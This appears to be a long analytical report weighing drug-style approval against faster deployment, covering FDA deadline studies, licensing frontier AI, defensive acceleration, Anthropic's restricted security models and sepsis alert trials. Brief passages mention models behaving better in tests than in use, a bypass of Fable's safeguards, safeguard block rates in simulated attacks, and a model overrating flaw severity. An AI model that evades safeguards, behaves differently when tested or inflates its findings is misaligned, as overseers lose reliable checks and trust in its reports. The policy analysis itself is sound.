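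The numbers were so small that a few errors mattered, and each side accused the other of making some. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported that the FDA said its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings and said the FDA had missed a lot of them too. The corrections narrowed the gap from the original paper's 14% against 3%. If only three of the 13 near-deadline drugs belonged in the other group, chance could plausibly explain the remaining gap. The two sides also disagreed about how common near-deadline approvals were. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, while the figure in Carpenter's data was 28%.

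Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, worked on two rebuttals. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reported that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant with cleaned data and more controls. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, by Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), used the FDA's internal database and found no connection between the timing of a review and later safety problems among 219 drugs. Only 11 of those drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 got new warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to get a new black-box warning, possibly because their reviews were shorter or because the drugs were more novel.

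Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided the dispute over FDA deadlines by studying when in the year drugs were approved. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, almost 19% of approvals came in December. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before national holidays. No regulator they knew of had a December target, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think staff simply like to finish outstanding work before these dates. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospital stays, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The December drugs didn't look harder to judge than the others, and companies didn't seem to be timing their applications for December. The paper roughly estimates that the rushes lead to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths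 a year, based on voluntary reports, which tend to miss many cases.

The December finding supports Carpenter's claim that haste does some harm. But it is weak evidence for longer trials, because the rushed drugs had been through trials like the rest. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the problems arise at the very end of the review, when the FDA settles the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. They and Cohen's team also concede that faster approval might do net good. If regulators are too cautious in general, a rushed review could bring them closer to the right standard. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, Carpenter proposed more money for FDA staff, which people who complain about slow reviews could also support.

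### Where the drug model fits AI badly

Carpenter, a leading expert on drug approval, doubts that a similar process would work yet for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). In a paper supported by the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carpenter and Ezell examine whether AI regulators would have what the FDA relies on.

FDA reviewers can pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. An AI model can change after its release, because people other than its developer can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and either can change what it is capable of. A regulator would have to decide how much change makes a new product. The company that deploys a model may not be its developer, and may lack the access or skill to test it properly. A failed drug is also harmless if nobody uses it, but a model can be stolen even if its developer never releases it.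 Approval might therefore have to come before training, when there is no model to test.

Drug reviewers also have a fair idea of what might go wrong. They know that drugs often damage the liver, how to measure the damage, and how likely it is to lead to a transplant or death. For frontier AI, nobody can write a complete list of possible harms, let alone attach probabilities to them. Developers often hire testers to attack a model, but the testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

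An AI model can cause harm in countries whose governments never approved it, so one country's check does little if a laboratory elsewhere can release a similar model. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter far more for AI than they have for medicine. With drugs, Europe moved towards the stricter American standards, contrary to the common worry that countries would compete by loosening their rules.

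People who want proof first also worry about enforcement. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing like that exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get tests done once a drug is on sale. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. Enforcement is easier for the largest AI models, because few firms can afford to train one and the operators of big data centres could notice when somebody does.

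Carpenter and Ezell would keep the testing and the habit of learning from it. They suggest that governments could begin with lighter rules, such as making developers register models and report incidents, and use the results to work out what a meaningful test would be. American drug law developed in roughly this way, since from 1906 until the 1938 law the government could act only against drugs already on sale. They admit that if governments go slowly, the worst harm might happen before anyone has learned how to prevent it.

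David Sacks and Carpenter both think a drug-style licence is a poor fit for today's AI models, but Carpenter and Ezell see that as a reason to improve testing.

### Whether the benefits are real

The AI Now Institute thinks that FDA-style rules suit particular uses of AI much better than they suit general models, because someone can check whether a tool does a specific job. It also complains that policymakers argue about AI's harms but take its benefits for granted. Regulators need evidence of both to weigh them against each other.

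The complaint dates from 2024 and no longer fits AI in general well, because the models have become far more capable, but it still applies to many products. Hospitals widely adopted early computer aids for reading mammograms and Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent studies found that both did much less than people had hoped. In the cost-of-delay formula, the benefit per person, $\Delta r$, was close to unknown when hospitals bought them. If $\Delta r$ is zero, delay does patients no harm, however many there are.

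The institute argues against releasing tools first and collecting the evidence afterwards, because companies have the strongest reason to cooperate before they can sell, and the FDA's power drops sharply once a product is on the market. The 59 unfinished drug studies are good evidence for that. The institute also criticizes the FDA, saying that its hurdles reduce competition, that too many people move between the agency and the industry, and that funding reviews from company fees gives the companies leverage.

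### The FDA loosens its rules for decision support

On 6 January 2026 the FDA moved in the other direction, publishing new guidance on clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician warnings or advice about a particular patient. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, say the guidance relaxed key requirements that apply to medical devices. Many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take a patient's medical history would probably have needed the FDA's agreement under the old policy, and may now reach clinics without it. One of the main conditions for avoiding review is still that a doctor can see how the software reached its advice. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency should "get out of the way". The rules may change again, since the FDA has also consulted on devices that use generative AI.

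Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan study medical AI at the University of Maryland. They expect some patients to get better advice and easier access to care, and they don't ask the FDA to reverse the change. But they object that research now has to catch up with use, and they worry most about two gaps.

The first concerns software that acts by itself, such as a chatbot from the company Doctronic that began renewing prescriptions in a Utah pilot the same week. Doctors step in when the software refers a difficult case to them, so the arrangement depends on the software recognising difficult cases. Goodman and Morgan say AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams.

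When a chatbot takes a patient's history and hands the patient over to a doctor, it has to select what goes in the summary. If it leaves out too much, the doctor may miss something, and if it includes too much, the doctor may overlook the important part or order needless tests. Being able to trace where the advice came from doesn't solve this. Researchers would have to test different summaries with real clinicians to find out which ones lead to better decisions.

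As researchers in the field, Goodman and Morgan would benefit from the funding they call for. But their argument fits what Carpenter says about incentives. When a company needs approval, it has to produce data. Without that requirement, outside researchers will depend on whatever data companies volunteer, and Goodman and Morgan fear that nobody will look closely until patients get hurt. They think this could hurt companies too, since people may distrust even a safe product that no independent researcher has checked.

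### The people who lose out while tests run

The main reply to these arguments is that waiting for proof also harms people. If beta blockers were already saving lives in 1974, heart attack patients died for lack of them while the FDA waited for a better trial. Advocates of proof can't answer this by saying that patients in general gain from trials, because the people who die waiting aren't the ones who benefit later.

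They reply in part that untested products also harm people, and harm more of them when most products fail. They add that tests needn't always take years. Goodman and Morgan suggest small studies in which clinicians work through made-up cases, alongside larger trials with real patients.

The most detailed answer comes from Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs and advises regulators. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, they predict that AI will find promising drugs much faster, which will make trials the slowest step and increase the pressure to skip them. They want the FDA to state what uncertainty each piece of evidence it demands is supposed to remove. They think it should accept laboratory data or a small study when either can remove that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial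 when nothing else can.

Their example of a needless trial is one for a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological drug. Chemists can often compare the copy with the original so closely that another trial in patients adds little. Niazi develops such drugs and so has an interest in this, though the FDA has been moving the same way. At the other extreme, they imagine an Alzheimer's drug that works through a mechanism nobody has tested in people. They say a computer model can't replace a trial there, however confident its predictions. They would also make companies check any model they rely on against real patients' outcomes, since checking it against other models proves little.

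This rule is sensible and would get rid of some delays that protect nobody. It wouldn't have settled the argument over beta blockers, because the two sides disagreed about whether any real doubt remained in 1974.

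## The view that protective AI should be hurried and dangerous AI held back

Differential development means hurrying the technologies that protect people and holding back those that endanger them. People who argue over drug approval, by contrast, mostly want one pace for every drug and disagree about how fast it should be. Differential development began with worries about far worse harms than a bad drug, such as engineered plagues and AI that escapes human control. In 2026, AI that finds security flaws in software gave the idea a practical test.

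### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

In *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. He thought bans were unreliable. If a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, somebody will probably build it, because no government can watch every laboratory. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a weapon that copies itself, since a single breach could kill everyone. However, governments can often influence which technology arrives first, and Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors as early as possible and biological weapons as late as possible.

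He treated an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally as neutral, unless a responsible country makes it. He also put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies most worth promoting. It could help with other dangers, he thought, and people would have to face its own dangers sooner or later. (He returned to the question of when to build it in a 2026 model.)

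In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argued that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but that AI is different enough to deserve unusual care. His main concern was superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* presents the essay as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and to the growing movement for faster technological progress.

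Buterin called his alternative d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Decentralized and democratic" is his main addition to Bostrom's view. He wanted protective tools that work even if nobody can be sure the good side is in charge. In the 2042 pandemic he imagines, people have air filters, pocket virus testers and open instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility, and the outbreak dies out without anyone ordering a lockdown.

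Critics in AI safety replied that this might work over fifty years, but that superintelligence could be six years away, so somebody also had to slow dangerous AI. Buterin thought this was the best argument against him. In *d/acc* (2025), he first proposed legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it in advance. If that wasn't enough, he favoured building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One version would use chips that stop working unless three international bodies sign a permit every week.

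### The tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would hurry

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) turns the general idea into a list of tools to build. Some are for understanding, such as AI that forecasts events, checks facts or helps with hard moral questions. These might let a government see a crisis coming or avoid a disastrous decision.

A second group of tools would help people coordinate. An AI negotiator could search through far more possible deals than diplomats have time for, and it could handle secrets that neither side wants to show the other. AI could also check whether countries keep a treaty, which matters because some treaties fail only for lack of trust. The paper admits that a small clique might use such tools to seize power, or that someone might use a tool meant for binding commitments to make threats more credible.

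The rest of the list is AI that guards against particular dangers. It includes tools that research AI safety, protect powerful models from theft, watch for new pandemics, or screen orders for materials that could be used to make a dangerous virus.

The paper doesn't expect anyone to bring a tool forward by decades, since companies will build most useful things soon after they become possible. For a tool with an obvious market, the gain may be weeks. For a tool that few people would pay for, it might be many months or even years. A gain that small could still matter a great deal if it changes the order in which a danger and its remedy arrive. The time that people spend exposed is roughly

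$$E = \max(0,\ t_P + u - t_D)$$

where $t_P$ is the date when the protective tool exists, $u$ is the time people need to put it to work, and $t_D$ is the date when the danger arrives. Suppose AI that helps people make a dangerous virus arrives in March. A screening tool that would catch them is ready in June, and laboratories need two months to install it. People are exposed for five months. If someone finishes the tool two months sooner, they are exposed for three, and if someone finishes it five months sooner, they aren't exposed at all. If laboratories would have had the screening running by January anyway, the extra work gains nothing.

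AI's rapid progress makes delays to protective tools more serious, because a defence may run on a model several months older than the one used to attack it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to speed a tool up:

- collect the data it needs, and write tests that developers can aim at
- build the software around an AI model that makes it good at one task, even if the next model makes that work obsolete
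- persuade AI companies and governments to spend computing power on it
- remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface or a lack of trust

The last one may be the most important. For the diabetic eye exam, $u$ was enormous.

Supporters of this view put most of their effort into speeding up protective AI and much less into slowing dangerous AI. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons. Nearly everyone welcomes a better pandemic monitor, while people who try to slow a technology make enemies of those building it. Also, anyone can build a tool without permission, but a delay fails as soon as one developer ignores it. The paper suggests that about 30% of people working on existential risks should already be working to speed up protective AI. That figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and it depends on how many of the protective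 tools companies would build anyway. Businesses and politicians would pay well for better forecasts but have less reason to pay for research into whether AI systems are safe, so outside effort would probably speed up the safety research more.

### Governments that adopt late

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, applied the same reasoning to the people who are supposed to oversee AI. American federal agencies were adopting AI more slowly than private companies, and Vaintrob expected the gap to grow. A regulator without AI tools may be unable to follow what AI companies are doing, because the companies act faster than it can and produce more material than its staff can read. An agency without technical staff can't judge the products it buys, so its suppliers gain influence over it. Power may also shift within the government towards offices that have the tools to take on more work.

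Vaintrob also warns that excessive caution now could cause a harmful rush to adopt AI later. If agencies hold back for years, the pressure to automate builds until a crisis or a change of leadership releases it, and then they adopt everything at once. By that time the AI is likely to be more powerful and harder to test, and fewer companies may sell it, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. Staff who have never used AI tools for small jobs would have to use them for critical ones with little time for checks.

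This is a forecast, and Vaintrob doesn't test it against past cases. The case of steroids for premature birth gives it some support, since the harm probably came from scaling up quickly in places that weren't ready. But an agency that waits can learn from other people's mistakes, and Vaintrob accepts that early adoption has its own dangers. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could abuse them, rival countries might speed up in response, and officials who get comfortable with AI might automate more than they can safely handle.

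Vaintrob rejects a general push in either direction, but recommends that agencies hire technical staff, test systems themselves and buy vetted products faster, and that someone outside government keep teams of experts ready in case a rush comes anyway. Vaintrob also notes that agencies drop burdensome safety rules when they are short of capacity, especially in a crisis, so a few easy rules may protect people better than many burdensome ones.

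### One model in two versions

Software security is a good test of differential development because defenders and attackers use the same skill. A program that finds a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an intruder in, helps the owner repair it and an attacker exploit it. Such a program is neutral under Bostrom's rule, and whether it protects people depends on who gets it first.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing, giving its new Mythos model to a small group of organisations that look after important software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the project started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft and Google, and added 150 more in June, some of them in power, water and healthcare. A week later Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, with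 safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic has since sold the same underlying model under two names, as *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block most security work, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass a check. This gives defenders a head start without Anthropic having to choose between releasing the model to everyone and keeping it from everyone.

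Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set more detailed rules for defenders in October, with three levels of access. Todd describes who qualifies in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The broadest level is for people who defend systems or analyse flaws, including regional hospitals and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. The next is for organisations that test defences by attacking them with the owner's permission. The last is for a few organisations that test things like power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

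Anthropic tested the levels on simulated multi-step attacks. The public model always refused at the first request. At the broadest defender level, the model blocked 46 of 50 attempts. At the level for attack testers, it blocked none and completed 34 of 50, the same number as with no safeguards.

This is differential development, but it is quite different from what Buterin had in mind. He wanted tools that protect people without a central authority deciding who the good guys are. Here a company decides, with a government's help for the most sensitive work.

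### What the restrictions cost defenders

The only direct evidence is a few anecdotes. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whose request the safeguards blocked in the morning and whose application Anthropic approved that afternoon. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* describes a user who waited a few days and afterwards still couldn't use the model to write ransomware. Reclaim Security, which had also been accepted, complained that the default safeguards mistake a defender's research for an attacker's, though its statement was partly an advertisement. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the broadest level within days, and says reviews for attack testers take a few weeks.

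Those waits are short, but these stories come from people who got in. People who gave up after the first refusal, or never heard of the programme, are as hard to find as the patients who missed an eye exam.

According to Anthropic's help page, its verification programme covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models before October. A town water company outside Glasswing therefore had to wait about six months longer than Microsoft for Mythos with reduced safeguards. Going elsewhere may not have helped much, since OpenAI restricted its security model to verified defenders in late April. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says that even approved users need a lot of money to run these models, so the restrictions and the price together favour rich defenders.

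Access can also stop altogether. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that US export controls interrupted access to both models after someone found a way round Fable's safeguards. The models were back by 1 July, three weeks after the public launch, with a filter that blocks the bypass method in over 99% of cases.

### The repair backlog

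Six months is a long time for defenders to go without the best tool, but finding a flaw makes them no safer until somebody repairs it. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has been counting repairs using a public ledger in which Anthropic records flaws that its models found in open-source software, the free shared code that most other software relies on.

By 2 November Anthropic had found 37,966 possible flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger listed 7,349 of them, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that had been withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had still to report 193 and had reported 4,866 to maintainers, the people who look after the code, often as volunteers. Only 217 were marked as fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) says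 that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous two months.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its count makes the record look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared that count with Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 flaws that maintainers had repaired, whether or not they had replied to the report. Cornelißen also has an interest, as the operator of a much smaller flaw-finding project. Large companies in Glasswing also fix flaws in their own products, and those fixes don't appear in the ledger. Anthropic says its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but that figure comes from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half of them said how many they had repaired.

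Even by the better figure, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. At the average pace since April, about 90 a month, fixing the rest would take four years even if nobody reported anything new. That is probably an overestimate, because some of the reports will need no repair, but finding flaws months later matters little while the backlog is that long. For open-source software, at least, giving more people Mythos in April would mostly have lengthened the backlog. In the formula, the restrictions delayed $t_P$ by six months for some defenders, while $u$ was a matter of years.

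Caution delayed some of Anthropic's vulnerability reports. The company had people check findings before sending them out, to avoid flooding maintainers with false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), they had checked about 6,000 of 29,000 by October. The company then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Skipping the check moves the work to the maintainers, and the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, suggests how much work that can be. He received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, 6 were minor, and 9 were still waiting for an assessment.

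When it started a wider security programme in October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would say to start with the most likely bottleneck. Here, that means providing tools that check and repair flaws, and money for the people who have to approve the repairs. Cornelißen's project checks every finding and attaches proof before reporting it. It has reported only 120 flaws, but maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

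### Protective tools in the wrong hands

The most obvious objection to hurrying a protective tool is that attackers may get it too. Fable's safeguards failed within weeks of its launch, and a thief could copy the model. The reply is that defenders need exclusive access only long enough to repair what the tool finds. At the present pace, those repairs would take years for open-source software, but the head start before Fable came out was two months.

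So far the damage looks small. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and attackers have used two of them. In the first half of 2026, they used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with any AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that the restrictions worked, or that attackers already have enough older flaws to use. These counts cover flaws that defenders found and published, and an attacker who found a new one with AI would have good reason to keep it secret.

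The duplicates are more worrying. VulnCheck thinks many of them are flaws that someone else found while Anthropic's report sat in the queue. If so, others may be finding the same flaws without reporting them, which makes the backlog dangerous. Independent discovery also weakens the case for restricting defenders, because restrictions don't keep a flaw secret when others can find it without Mythos.

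### Speeding up AI in general

Another worry is that work on a protective tool speeds up AI as a whole, and so brings the dangers forward too. In the formula, $t_D$ moves along with $t_P$. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that this depends on the tool. They expect tiny effects from an AI negotiator, which is far from the core of AI research. Building one might add a little to the excitement and investment around AI, but it would also employ people who might otherwise have been making AI more powerful.

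They accept the objection for tools such as AI that does safety research, since the same methods may help automate other AI research. The decision then depends on whether having the tool sooner is worth more than the preparation time lost. Suppose hurrying the tool brings the danger forward by one month, but leaves people exposed for two months instead of eight. That is probably worthwhile. If the danger comes three months sooner and the exposure shrinks by only two, it probably isn't, because everyone also loses three months to prepare other defences. Nobody has good estimates of either number, and people disagree about how bad it is to bring powerful AI forward at all.

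They also raise the opposite problem, that the extra effort may change nothing because companies would have done the work anyway. They suggest choosing tools that the market neglects or aiming for a short lead at a critical moment, though the second option requires knowing when that moment will be.

### False confidence

A protective tool can also do harm if it doesn't work. Vaintrob warns that clumsy safeguards can raise overall risk, because they use up effort that could have gone into better defences and make a problem look solved when it isn't.

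The flaw-finding tools show how this could happen. On the CyberGym test, AI models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but that figure covers only the 17% or so that outside security firms had checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A manager who saw only the early CyberGym score would think the software much safer than it is, and one who saw only the 94.2% or 91.5% figure would think the scanner much more reliable than it is. Fable's safeguards carry a similar risk for its customers, who, as Forrester notes, depend on a control they don't operate.

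Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt have a partial answer, since they want better tests for protective tools. But CyberGym was such a test, and a high score on it hasn't produced many repairs. The kidney alerts were also meant to protect people, and they didn't help in the largest trial. People who want proof first have the better argument here, because calling a tool protective only describes what its makers want it to do. The benefit per person has to be established with evidence, as it does for a drug.

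### What would show that a delay left people exposed

To show that a restriction harmed somebody, an investigator would need to identify an attack that used a flaw the restricted tool could have found. The investigator would have to test a version of the tool from before the flaw became public, because a newer model may have read about the flaw in training, and run it on the software as it was then. They would also have to count the false alarms, since a correct warning among hundreds of false ones may not have helped.

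The delay must also have made a difference. The defender must have asked for access and been refused, still been waiting when the attack came, or have a good record of using such tools when it could get them. With the tool, it would also have to have repaired the flaw in time. Blaming the delay without showing this repeats the mistake in the largest estimates of deaths from drug lag, which assume that every patient would have received the drug at once.

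A rough, invented example gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose restrictions hide 10,000 genuine flaws from defenders, and attackers later use 130 of them, or 1.3%, the rate for AI-found flaws so far. If defenders with earlier access would have fixed one in eight of those in time, they would have closed about 16. Defenders who repair the most dangerous flaws first would do better, and an attack using just one of the 16 could shut down a hospital, so the harm from the restrictions could still be serious.

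Comparing groups would be better than reconstructing single attacks. The first 50 Glasswing members had Mythos about two months before the next 150, but most of the first group were probably already far better protected, so a plain comparison would overstate how much the model helped. If Anthropic has more qualified applicants than it can take on at once, it could choose the first ones by lottery and compare the two groups' unrepaired flaws and break-ins over the following months. This would do little harm to those who waited, because some applicants would have to wait anyway. Anthropic already has the application dates, and maintainers publish many of their fixes. The hardest part would be getting participants to report their break-ins.

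## Clinical decision support: do good early results hold up?

Hospitals have used clinical decision support long enough for researchers to compare early results with later trials, a comparison that cyber defence lacks. If good early results usually hold up, patients die while hospitals wait for trials, but if the results usually fade, waiting saves a lot of effort and sometimes lives.

The benefit of the kidney alerts faded. Sepsis alerts have a longer and more mixed record. Sepsis can kill quickly, early antibiotics help, and the first signs are easy to mistake for something else, so software that monitors every patient's record and alerts staff is an obvious idea.

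### The Johns Hopkins sepsis alert

The best-known success is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from test results, vital signs and notes. Its developers installed it in five Johns Hopkins hospitals and in 2022 reported on 590,736 patients it had monitored. They analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill they were, patients were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a difference of 3.3 deaths per 100 patients.

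Scientific American reported that the results suggested TREWS had reduced deaths. Suchi Saria, one of the researchers, also founded the company that develops it. TREWS may have reduced deaths, but the study measured an association. All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow or missing ones and did not directly compare care with and without TREWS. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm. The same team found that they dismissed more alerts during evening and night shifts, and for patients who lacked the typical symptoms or were very ill in other ways. Some of those patients were probably more likely to die whatever the software did.

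An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 500 patients have typical sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 500 have an unusual form and 20% die. Clinicians confirm the alert for 80% of the typical patients and 40% of the others, and confirming it does not affect whether a patient survives. Of the 600 patients with a confirmed alert, 80 die (13.3%). Of the other 400, 70 die (17.5%). The death rate is 24% lower in the confirmed group only because a larger share of its patients have typical sepsis.

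The Hopkins team adjusted for differences of this kind, which probably removed much of the problem. But they could adjust only for what was in the records, which may not show that a ward was short-staffed or a doctor unusually attentive. On the other hand, the study counted doctors who read the alert and treated the patient without clicking "confirm" as not having responded, which would make the alert look less useful than it was.

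### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals used the sepsis model that Epic, the medical records company, released in 2018. An outside test in 2021 found that it caught only 33% of patients with sepsis, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

Other hospitals got different results with Epic's sepsis model. Researchers often score such models by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. One likely reason for the weak results is that the model treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors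 already suspected.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures held up.

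The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also excluded 10% to 30% of the cases, depending on the health system, because those patients became septic in the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model isn't meant to be used that early.

In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old model, three years after Epic had replaced it. So an early adopter can end up using a tool for years after a better one becomes available.

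### What trials of sepsis alerts found

A high AUC doesn't show that patients do better, and few researchers have checked whether they do. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts had measured what happened in real care.

Small randomised trials mostly show that alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that, in a Thai trial, 68.4% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the other patients. In an American trial of 598 patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the typical wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. In another trial, which paged clinicians when a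 patient was about to miss the recommended treatment, 22.7% of the alert group got the full treatment, compared with 17.1% of the control group. The death rates were 8.4% and 8.3%, though *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* notes that the trial was too small to judge the effect on deaths.

Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled the seven randomised trials they could find, with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the range of plausible effects ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. They concluded there wasn't enough evidence to recommend screening, although guidelines strongly recommend it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death, with a plausible range of 9% to 29%. Most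 of those 18 can't have been randomised trials, since Ein Alshaeba and colleagues found only seven.

The randomised trials and the looser studies have similar central estimates, so they don't contradict each other. The trials were too small to tell a useful alert from a useless one, so their non-significant results are not evidence that the alerts fail.

A much larger trial came out in December 2024. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that Yaseen Arabi and colleagues studied 60,055 ward patients in Saudi Arabia and found fewer in-hospital deaths within 90 days when wards had alerts. All 45 wards started without alerts and got them at randomly assigned times. The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, so Covid arrived partway through. Statisticians can adjust for the date in a trial like this, but the pandemic makes that harder than usual.

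The alert in that trial was a three-item bedside score that any nurse can work out by hand. According to NEJM Clinician, the hospitals trained staff to use the alerts and expected them to acknowledge each one and record what they did. The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives therefore comes from a very simple tool whose users had clear instructions. Critical Care Reviews notes that hospitals still have to weigh a small drop in deaths against false alarms and complications from extra antibiotics.

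### Whether anyone answers the alert

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. If a system catches 80% of sepsis cases and staff act on 75% of its alerts, 60% of patients with sepsis get help from it. If it catches 33% of cases and staff act on half of its alerts, about 17% get help. The same software can therefore succeed in a trial at one hospital and fail at another because staff respond differently to its alerts.

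Staff who see too many alerts start to ignore them, including the correct ones, a problem called alert fatigue. There were signs of it at Hopkins, where clinicians were less likely to answer a TREWS alert when there had been many others in the previous 24 hours. False alarms make it worse. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to check between 24 and 69 of the new Epic model's warnings to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

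Clinicians answered 89% of TREWS sepsis alerts, 73% of them within three hours. The developers thought this was because the software raised relatively few alerts, flagging about 7% of patients, and because clinicians agreed that the patient had sepsis in 38% of the cases they assessed. It also worked inside the patient's record and showed the reasons for its warning. Before each hospital switched it on, the team met with staff, ran the software silently to see how many alerts it would raise, and tried it with a small group. Nobody has tested which of these steps mattered most.

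Even when doctors respond to alerts often, patients may not benefit. Doctors in Nanjing responded to the kidney alerts by giving more fluids, and their patients did no better.

### AI Consult in Kenya

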